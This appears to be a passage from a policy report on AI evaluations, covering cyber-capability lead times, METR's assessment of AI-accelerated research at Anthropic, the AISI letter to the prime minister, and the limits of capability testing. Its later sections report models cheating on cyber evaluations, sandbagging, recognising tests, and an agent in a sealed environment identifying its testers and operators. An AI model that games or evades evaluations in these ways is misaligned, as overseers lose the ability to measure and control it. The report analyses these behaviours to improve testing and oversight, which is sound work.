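If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at cyber attacks as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. An organisation that started preparing on 1 December and needed six months would be ready at the beginning of June, possibly more than two months too late. AISI would need most of the same period to build another range like Zero Energy. If it waited for models to solve one range before starting the next, an open-weight model able to solve the first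 could be released before the second was ready.

Attackers who can buy illegally resold access to a closed model and get round its safeguards will not have to wait four to seven months for open weights. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors were affected.

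The rise began about five months after AISI's first results on Claude Mythos Preview, close to the gap AISI measured. But the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no ability a typical attacker lacks. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and they succeeded mainly against organisations that had neglected basic security. They did not require the skill that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

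## Automated AI research: METR's assessment of Anthropic and the letter to the British prime minister

All these warning times depend on how fast AI improves, and AI models now do part of the research that improves them. If that research speeds up, every dangerous ability will arrive sooner, whether it concerns pathogens, computer networks or something nobody tests for yet. Work on protection may not speed up as much. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and the results of the large laboratory trial in biology appeared six months after its last session. AI can shorten some of this work, but biology experiments still have to wait for cells to grow.

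Under the earlier formula for alert thresholds, halving ability's doubling time squares the safety margin. The margin of 3.8 based on AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks would become about 14. Evaluators therefore want to detect a speedup in research before its effects show up in tests of particular dangers.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

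METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then gets suitable tools and attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model earned its score by a trick instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates:

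p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

Results vary a lot between tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than of an experienced employee's.

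METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Starting from GPT-5, the leading models' horizons would reach 16 hours in July 2026 and about 30 hours by November at that pace. But METR could not confirm such figures with its set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had noted that its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks beyond the newest models' abilities. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

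The halfway point of the curve then lies beyond most of the tasks, so its position depends on a handful of failures. Adding longer tasks is slow because people have to do them first. Timing three experts on each of 40 tasks that take a working week would take 4,800 hours.

Even inside the reliable range, a tenfold increase in time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.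 A consistent error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An untested possibility is that METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, in which case those tasks look shorter than they are and the true trend is faster than measured.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new evidence from public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D). Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were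 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons describe models working alone, while most research still combines people and models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, on sale by February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, on sale from June. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a newer model helps researchers more, but it comes from one task with a clear score, and many parts of research have no such score.

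### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

To find out whether such help makes a company's models improve faster, METR had to look inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. That comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

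The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented" and listing forecasts for a future model among the data. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems without people.) Still, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

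METR's usual checks before a release are much less extensive. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten working days of remote access (METR, 2026). Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026).

The central figure in the November assessment comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

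Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models, which required inside access, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The choice of method changed it more, with results ranging from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also has the problem Fithian found with time horizons, since a doubled slope means doubled progress only if every point on the index is about equally hard to gain.

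METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened and which findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. That reason is fair, because publishing ways to do research faster would shorten everybody's warning time. But the public now has only a benchmark trend that supports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and has to trust METR on the rest. Full publication might not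 have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and supports a subpoena to get it.

### A threshold that depends on expectations

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for this danger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy in effect since July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the redacted public version, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

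That is a reasonable reading, though METR's estimate does not match the threshold exactly. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. Also, if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads the second condition.

Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of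 1.97. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the danger is still small. The August wording mattered because it indicated to readers that the threshold had not been crossed.

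METR had also found problems with an earlier report, Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that research could speed up substantially long before AI automates all of it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument.

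By early November Anthropic's position had changed. Cotra quotes its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, the public alert came 118 days late.

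Counting expectations makes sense in a warning system, because a developer that waits for proof of acceleration loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide. But outsiders cannot test an expectation based on confidential forecasts. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met earlier or later on the same grounds, and outsiders could not have told from the public record which timing was right.

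### What else could explain the speed-up

The acceleration leaves defenders less time whatever its cause, so at first the cause hardly matters to them. It matters later because acceleration that comes from AI could lead to further acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need computing power to try out their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

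software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 3.5 to double progress without extra computing (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5). If labour and computing both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that fraction to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI's share to 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns computing for experiments, which is a separate input.

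The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI assistants for that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models made no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have made the same advance in training a year later. This would help explain why METR found only 1.4 with all developers included, since OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the earlier period. It does not explain the 1.8 times speed-up in METR's pilot, but in that pilot AI helped one person with one script, which is far less than doubling a company's progress.

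### The letter to Andy Burnham

On 29 November the two directors of AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. AISI published the letter the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter says that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models and that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

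In their main conclusion, the directors write that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that if nothing changes, AI may improve more quickly than people learn to supervise and control it. They also write that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This second point is easier to defend, because it describes what researchers know today and does not depend on how fast AI improves.

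*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the evidence includes AISI's own cyber measurements. The directors point to the fall in the doubling time from eight months to under five, and say the strongest models since February have improved faster still. These figures are solid evidence that one dangerous ability is growing more quickly. They are much weaker evidence of why, and they do not measure how much of AI research a model can do without people.

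Burnham told the committee that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". That is a stronger claim than the sentence he quoted from AISI, although he did read out its uncertainty. He wants the G-20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He had already spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

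This warning reached further than any other in these cases, going from the evaluators to the head of government and into parliament in about a day. By contrast, CISA in the United States was still waiting for access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it. The response so far consists of principles and talks. The G-20 leaders will not meet until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If the length of tasks models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown eightfold by then.

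### Measurements, forecasts and the case for slower effects

The public debate often treats METR's assessment, Anthropic's announcement and AISI's letter as one finding, but they make different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index is rising 1.9 times as fast | METR | Measurement, sensitive to method |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | METR | Judgement, partly from redacted evidence |
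| AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration | METR | Tentative estimate |
| Anthropic has met its acceleration threshold | Anthropic | Forecast |
| Abilities could outpace oversight and control | AISI | Forecast, "highly uncertain" |

Most researchers who expect slower effects accept the measurement but question how far it extends. Epoch AI also found acceleration, on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to training by trial and error because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Choosing a research direction is also open-ended, and it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

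Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The gap is a strong reason not to use time horizons to forecast when AI will replace researchers. It is weaker evidence against METR's twofold estimate, because a company can speed up a great deal by automating many short pieces of work.

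Such gains are limited, however, by the work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes 60 per cent of a research project six times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes half as long. If AI later did that 60 per cent instantly, the project would still be only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally, until AI took over some of the remaining work.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore separates the full automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than before, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion. For one to happen, better models must add research labour, that labour must add to total research effort even when computing is scarce, and the effort must produce better models. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that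 scarce computing makes extra labour almost useless, but computing could still become the bottleneck somewhat later. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year holds only if the acceleration compounds.

Before these results, forecasters were cautious about even a threefold speed-up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts, and superforecasters with strong records of prediction, how likely one would be if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median answer was 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 18 per cent. Both groups thought they would learn little from success on day-long tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027. By their standard, the informative tests are month-long and open-ended, and these are also the slowest to build and the hardest to score.

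The rival explanations predict different results for 2027. If Anthropic has only caught up with an earlier change in training, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI is compounding its own progress, the line should bend upwards again, and other developers' lines should later do the same. Evaluators will need scores for unreleased models to see such a bend early, but so far METR has published an assessment this detailed for only one developer.

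## Why a test can miss a danger, and the methods that would catch more

Developers base some of their most important decisions on a model failing a test. Every safety policy in METR's 2024 review used capability thresholds, and a developer that finds a model below its threshold can release it without the stronger protections. If the test missed an ability the model already had, the developer and the public get no warning of the danger.

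In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that the reasoning behind such decisions usually depends on two assumptions. One is that if a model does not show a dangerous ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to do harm. The other is that evaluators will see weaker "precursor" abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart consider both assumptions unsafe, and argue that more thorough testing of the present kind would not change that.

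### What a failed test proves

A success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but no number of failures can set an upper bound, because better elicitation might still bring a success. Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those tested. If a model gets 60 per cent on a standard set of cybersecurity questions, evaluators can expect about 60 per cent on more questions of the same kind. Real attacks involve different tasks, so the score may not predict how well the model would do on them.

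The researcher Luca Righetti describes almost the opposite problem. Righetti argues that a model that fails current tests is safe, but a model that passes them may not be dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, cites this view with approval. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the test is. An easy test covers only part of what an attack requires, so a model that really can't pass it almost certainly can't carry out the attack, and a pass proves little. If the test is as hard as the attack itself, a pass is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails might have passed with a slightly better attempt. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies to the easy test, because the evaluator can't be sure that a model that failed was unable to pass.

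To assess the risk of misuse, developers need to know how much attackers could get out of a model, which is less than a true upper bound on its abilities. Evaluators who can get more out of the model than any attacker therefore have a usable limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Evaluators can work with a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. Open Philanthropy wants tests to provide "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". Such a bound holds only against attackers with smaller budgets and no better methods.

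A test result also goes out of date. Somebody may invent a better technique for drawing out a model's abilities a year later, and if the weights are public or stolen, attackers can use it without the developer's knowledge. A government's hackers might match the evaluators' skill from the start. They may have little reason to use a model that is less capable than they are, but they have more reason once a model exceeds human ability or makes large attacks cheap to automate.

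The argument is strongest for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. Limits on what people can get it to do therefore offer little reassurance.

### Whether weaker abilities appear first

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways precursors can fail to give a warning. The gap between the weaker ability and the dangerous one may be so small that models cross it between two tests. Or both abilities may appear together because they have a common cause, such as a better training method. Testing more often and lowering the alert threshold can deal with a small gap, but not with abilities that appear together.

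Evaluations have a mixed record as early warnings so far. Anthropic got about three months' notice in biology from its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones two months before Anthropic announced a model that could finish it. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing, while the Astra models solved every run they completed. A score for partial progress might have shown more.

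Abilities that combine several skills, such as carrying out an attack in which a model must succeed at all five stages, are especially likely to appear suddenly.

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The jump in the second column supports testing the stages separately, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every component test may still carry out the whole attack.

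If the precursors give no warning of misuse, the developer can still catch the danger by testing the finished model before release. That is too late if the model causes harm during training, or while only the company's staff use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses this earlier period. OpenAI thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls safety cases an aspiration, because each level of AI ability brings new complexity.

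Forecasting from trends can add some warning time if the forecast includes a range. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, eight months and 4.7 months, imply growth by a factor of 1.7 or 2.4 over six months. Mythos Preview exceeded both trends, so a government should prepare for at least the faster one. It should also write down its forecast before each test, to learn how far off its forecasts usually are.

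Cheap tests might also help with forecasting. Open Philanthropy cites research that reduces models' scores on many benchmarks to three underlying components. Each component rises by a similar amount whenever developers multiply computing power by a given factor. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, general scores could show when an expensive test is worth running, but they would not predict a breakthrough that broke the pattern.

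### How much elicitation changes a score

GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in the cyber benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A buffer overflow is a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that let a model act. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the overflows at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

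Other measurements show smaller or less consistent gains. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of METR's work, further training raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points, while better scaffolding brought no statistically significant improvement. Changes to the scaffolding did help OpenAI's o1-preview a lot. Evaluators therefore cannot dismiss a technique because it brought no clear gain on an earlier model.

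A test can also miss a danger because it limits how much computing a model can use. In mid-2026 AISI found that raising this limit changed a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. The change in apparent speed makes it harder to set an alert threshold. If newer models make better use of extra computing, a fixed limit hides more of their ability, and the measured doubling time will be too long.

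Weak elicitation shortens the warning a test can give. Suppose better elicitation would double the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete. If that length doubles every 4.7 months as models improve, the weaker test detects each level of ability 4.7 months late. Open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months after closed ones, so evaluators could first report a dangerous ability at about the time anybody can download a model that has it.

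The remedy is to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort stops raising the score, and to publish results for several computing budgets instead of one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that tests may allow less computing, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. Evaluators also need to repeat old tests when methods improve, even if the model hasn't changed. One question Open Philanthropy wants researchers to answer is which improvements should trigger a new test.

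Elicitation should also fit the threat. In the molecular biology test described earlier, novices with models scored about half as high as the best model working alone. Expert elicitation therefore overstates what a novice would achieve today, but gives a better idea of what a novice could do once somebody publishes a good tool.

### Tasks unlike the real threat

A test can elicit a model's full ability and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Real attacks involve vague goals, changing surroundings and other people, which are all hard to reproduce in a test. Ziosi and colleagues add that most tests examine one model in isolation, although people increasingly use several together. More realistic tests are slower and more expensive, and some create security risks.

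Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that are critical bottlenecks in a specific path to catastrophe, and preferred tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyber attacks, to tests of general precursors, such as programming. It also wanted fine-grained scores and saw subtasks as useful for separating weaker models, as long as a high score required the model to find the subtasks and link them without help. A single test built this way could measure a dangerous ability and also detect the weaker abilities that give early warning.

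Human baselines help show what a model's score means. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the best model's score rose from 56 per cent to 87.7. People with doctorates scored 69.7 per cent, so the best model went from scoring below them to scoring above them. For dangerous abilities, evaluators often need baselines for both professionals and novices. These people must have enough time, training and reason to try hard, or beating their score may mean very little.

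A marginal-risk comparison shows how much danger the model adds. If a model completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks, it adds little for people who already have a search engine if novices using one complete 55 per cent, but a lot if they complete only 5 per cent. The most direct comparison is an uplift trial, such as those in biology, which also accounts for the skills people still have to supply themselves.

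Some scores overstate how dangerous a model is. A model may have seen the answers in training, so Open Philanthropy wanted benchmark developers to keep some tasks private and compare scores on them with scores on the public tasks. Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding this in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the records of the model's actions to tell a real attack from a trick that works only in the test. The same records can show where a test may have missed a dangerous ability, such as when a model failed because a tool crashed.

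### Ten failures in ten runs

Suppose a model attacks a cyber range ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The evaluators can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the model succeeds less than about 26 per cent of the time. At a 26 per cent success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of getting in.

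The table shows how many failures evaluators must observe to make a stronger claim. The costs are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy and on $2,500, the lower estimate for an attempt by Mythos Preview with its full token budget.

| Runs, all failures | Success rate is below | Cost at $168 a run | Cost at $2,500 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,700 | $25,000 |
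| 29 | 10% | $4,900 | $72,500 |
| 59 | 5% | $9,900 | $147,500 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,200 | $747,500 |

Most evaluators can afford to rule out a 5 per cent success rate at the lower price. Ruling out a 1 per cent rate at the higher price would cost more than twice as much as the specialists' time in the earlier estimate for building Zero Energy. Failed runs may also cost more than successful ones, because they tend to continue until the budget runs out.

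Repeated runs on one task tend to have similar results, so they often provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the correlation between METR's six runs on each task were 0.5, its 1,000 or so runs per model would give as much information about the average success rate as roughly 290 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical framework for data grouped in this way. AISI's newer tool, optstop, continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, so evaluators can use their computing where more runs would be most informative.

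Evaluators should publish a score with its margin of error and the number of runs used to calculate it. The margin should also account for the effect of prompt wording, since small changes in wording can alter results considerably. Evaluators can estimate this effect by varying the prompt from run to run.

Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation. A thousand runs of CyberSecEval 2 with the original scaffolding would have given a very precise estimate of 5 per cent, when the model could actually score above 70 per cent.

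### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research (2026) calls a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour evaluation awareness. It traces this ability to a general skill that models develop in training, reasoning about their own situation. The problem is therefore likely to grow as models improve. Apollo Research warns that evaluation awareness could undermine assessments that the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require.

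A capability evaluation can underestimate a model that sandbags, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. A model that knows it is being tested but tries its hardest still shows what it can do.

Making tests look more like real use helps, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a closed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

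Another method is to train the model further on correct answers, so that it can no longer easily withhold them. Researchers have tested this on "password-locked" models, which they trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training brought out the hidden abilities efficiently. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply good examples. It cannot work the same way for an attack no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

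Evaluators can also look for inconsistencies. If a model is excellent at ordinary programming but oddly poor at closely related security tasks, they should find out why before accepting the low score. AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a game where auditors examined models that might be hiding abilities. None of these methods can prove that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, but hiding an ability from several of them would be harder than hiding it from one.

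### Repeating the result elsewhere

A second team may find an ability that the first one missed. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, two teams working independently will both miss it 9 per cent of the time, and three will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. Teams that use the same prompts and the same benchmark will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second team helps most when it uses its own methods.

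Open Philanthropy suggested work on bounties for anyone who beats the scores that companies report. A bounty addresses weak elicitation by paying people to get better results from a model than the evaluator did. If many capable people try and nobody raises the score, that is better evidence of a limit than one company's own result. For dangerous abilities, the contest would have to be private and the participants vetted, so fewer people could take part and the evidence would be weaker.

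Repeating a test requires enough detail about the original. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first shared guidance from a network of government evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable, improve elicitation step by step and log results. The Canadian member argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons. This is sensible, though it means that only a few trusted bodies can repeat tests of the most dangerous abilities. The French member advises evaluators with little money to decide first which results would change somebody's decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

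Outside evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer often chose and paid the assessor and set the scope, and could sometimes veto negative findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to employees', and recommends that these evaluators publish detailed findings at least quarterly.

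### "Not on track"

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. It reasoned that if-then commitments fail if nobody can reliably tell whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers them.

In the call, Open Philanthropy sought three kinds of work. The first was harder benchmarks for AI agents, with tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. The second was research on measurement, including how abilities grow, how they relate to one another and how much elicitation adds. The third was better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators, including ways to check a model without seeing its weights. Open Philanthropy expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. A $200,000 grant would not have covered the specialists'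 time in the earlier estimate for Zero Energy.

An earlier funding call, from November 2023, had already paid for benchmarks that the British and American institutes used to test models before release. Funding can therefore produce useful tests fairly quickly. But Open Philanthropy noted that some existing tests were already almost too easy for the models, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from under 2 per cent to 25 per cent soon after its release. Evaluators have since built much harder cyber tests, and those have also become too easy.

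In October 2026 the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar diagnosis in guidance saying that progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes these as gaps in the cycles of training and evaluation. The guidance followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards standards for secure and transparent development. AISI wants to develop the missing technical practices with industry. These practices are voluntary for now, but AISI thinks they could later inform formal standards. Its emphasis on training also brings it closer to Barnett and Thiergart's view that testing a finished model can come too late.

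More than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives who met in Singapore in May judged that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst a model might do. They thought better tests of dangerous abilities might become critical within several months.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the remaining problems by what stands in the way of solving them. They find no scientific consensus on how to keep tests valid and reproducible as models improve, or on how to infer real-world effects from them. Money can buy more runs and better elicitation now, but it cannot settle those questions quickly. Ziosi and colleagues class the lack of independent assessment as a failure to put into practice what people already broadly agree on. Existing proposals include pooled funding for audits, regulators who assign assessors in rotation, and a legal right for assessors to publish critical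 findings.

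## Access to models: the 17-day interruption to British testing

Better methods do not help an evaluator who has no access to the model. In September 2026 AISI lost early access to some of the most advanced American models because the White House had asked the developers to let US agencies test the models first. AISI had no legal means of objecting.

### How access stopped and returned

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), the model has relaxed safeguards and only approved organisations can use it. Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*) adds that Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and had not bypassed AISI with any earlier model. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested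 its Astra model the same week.

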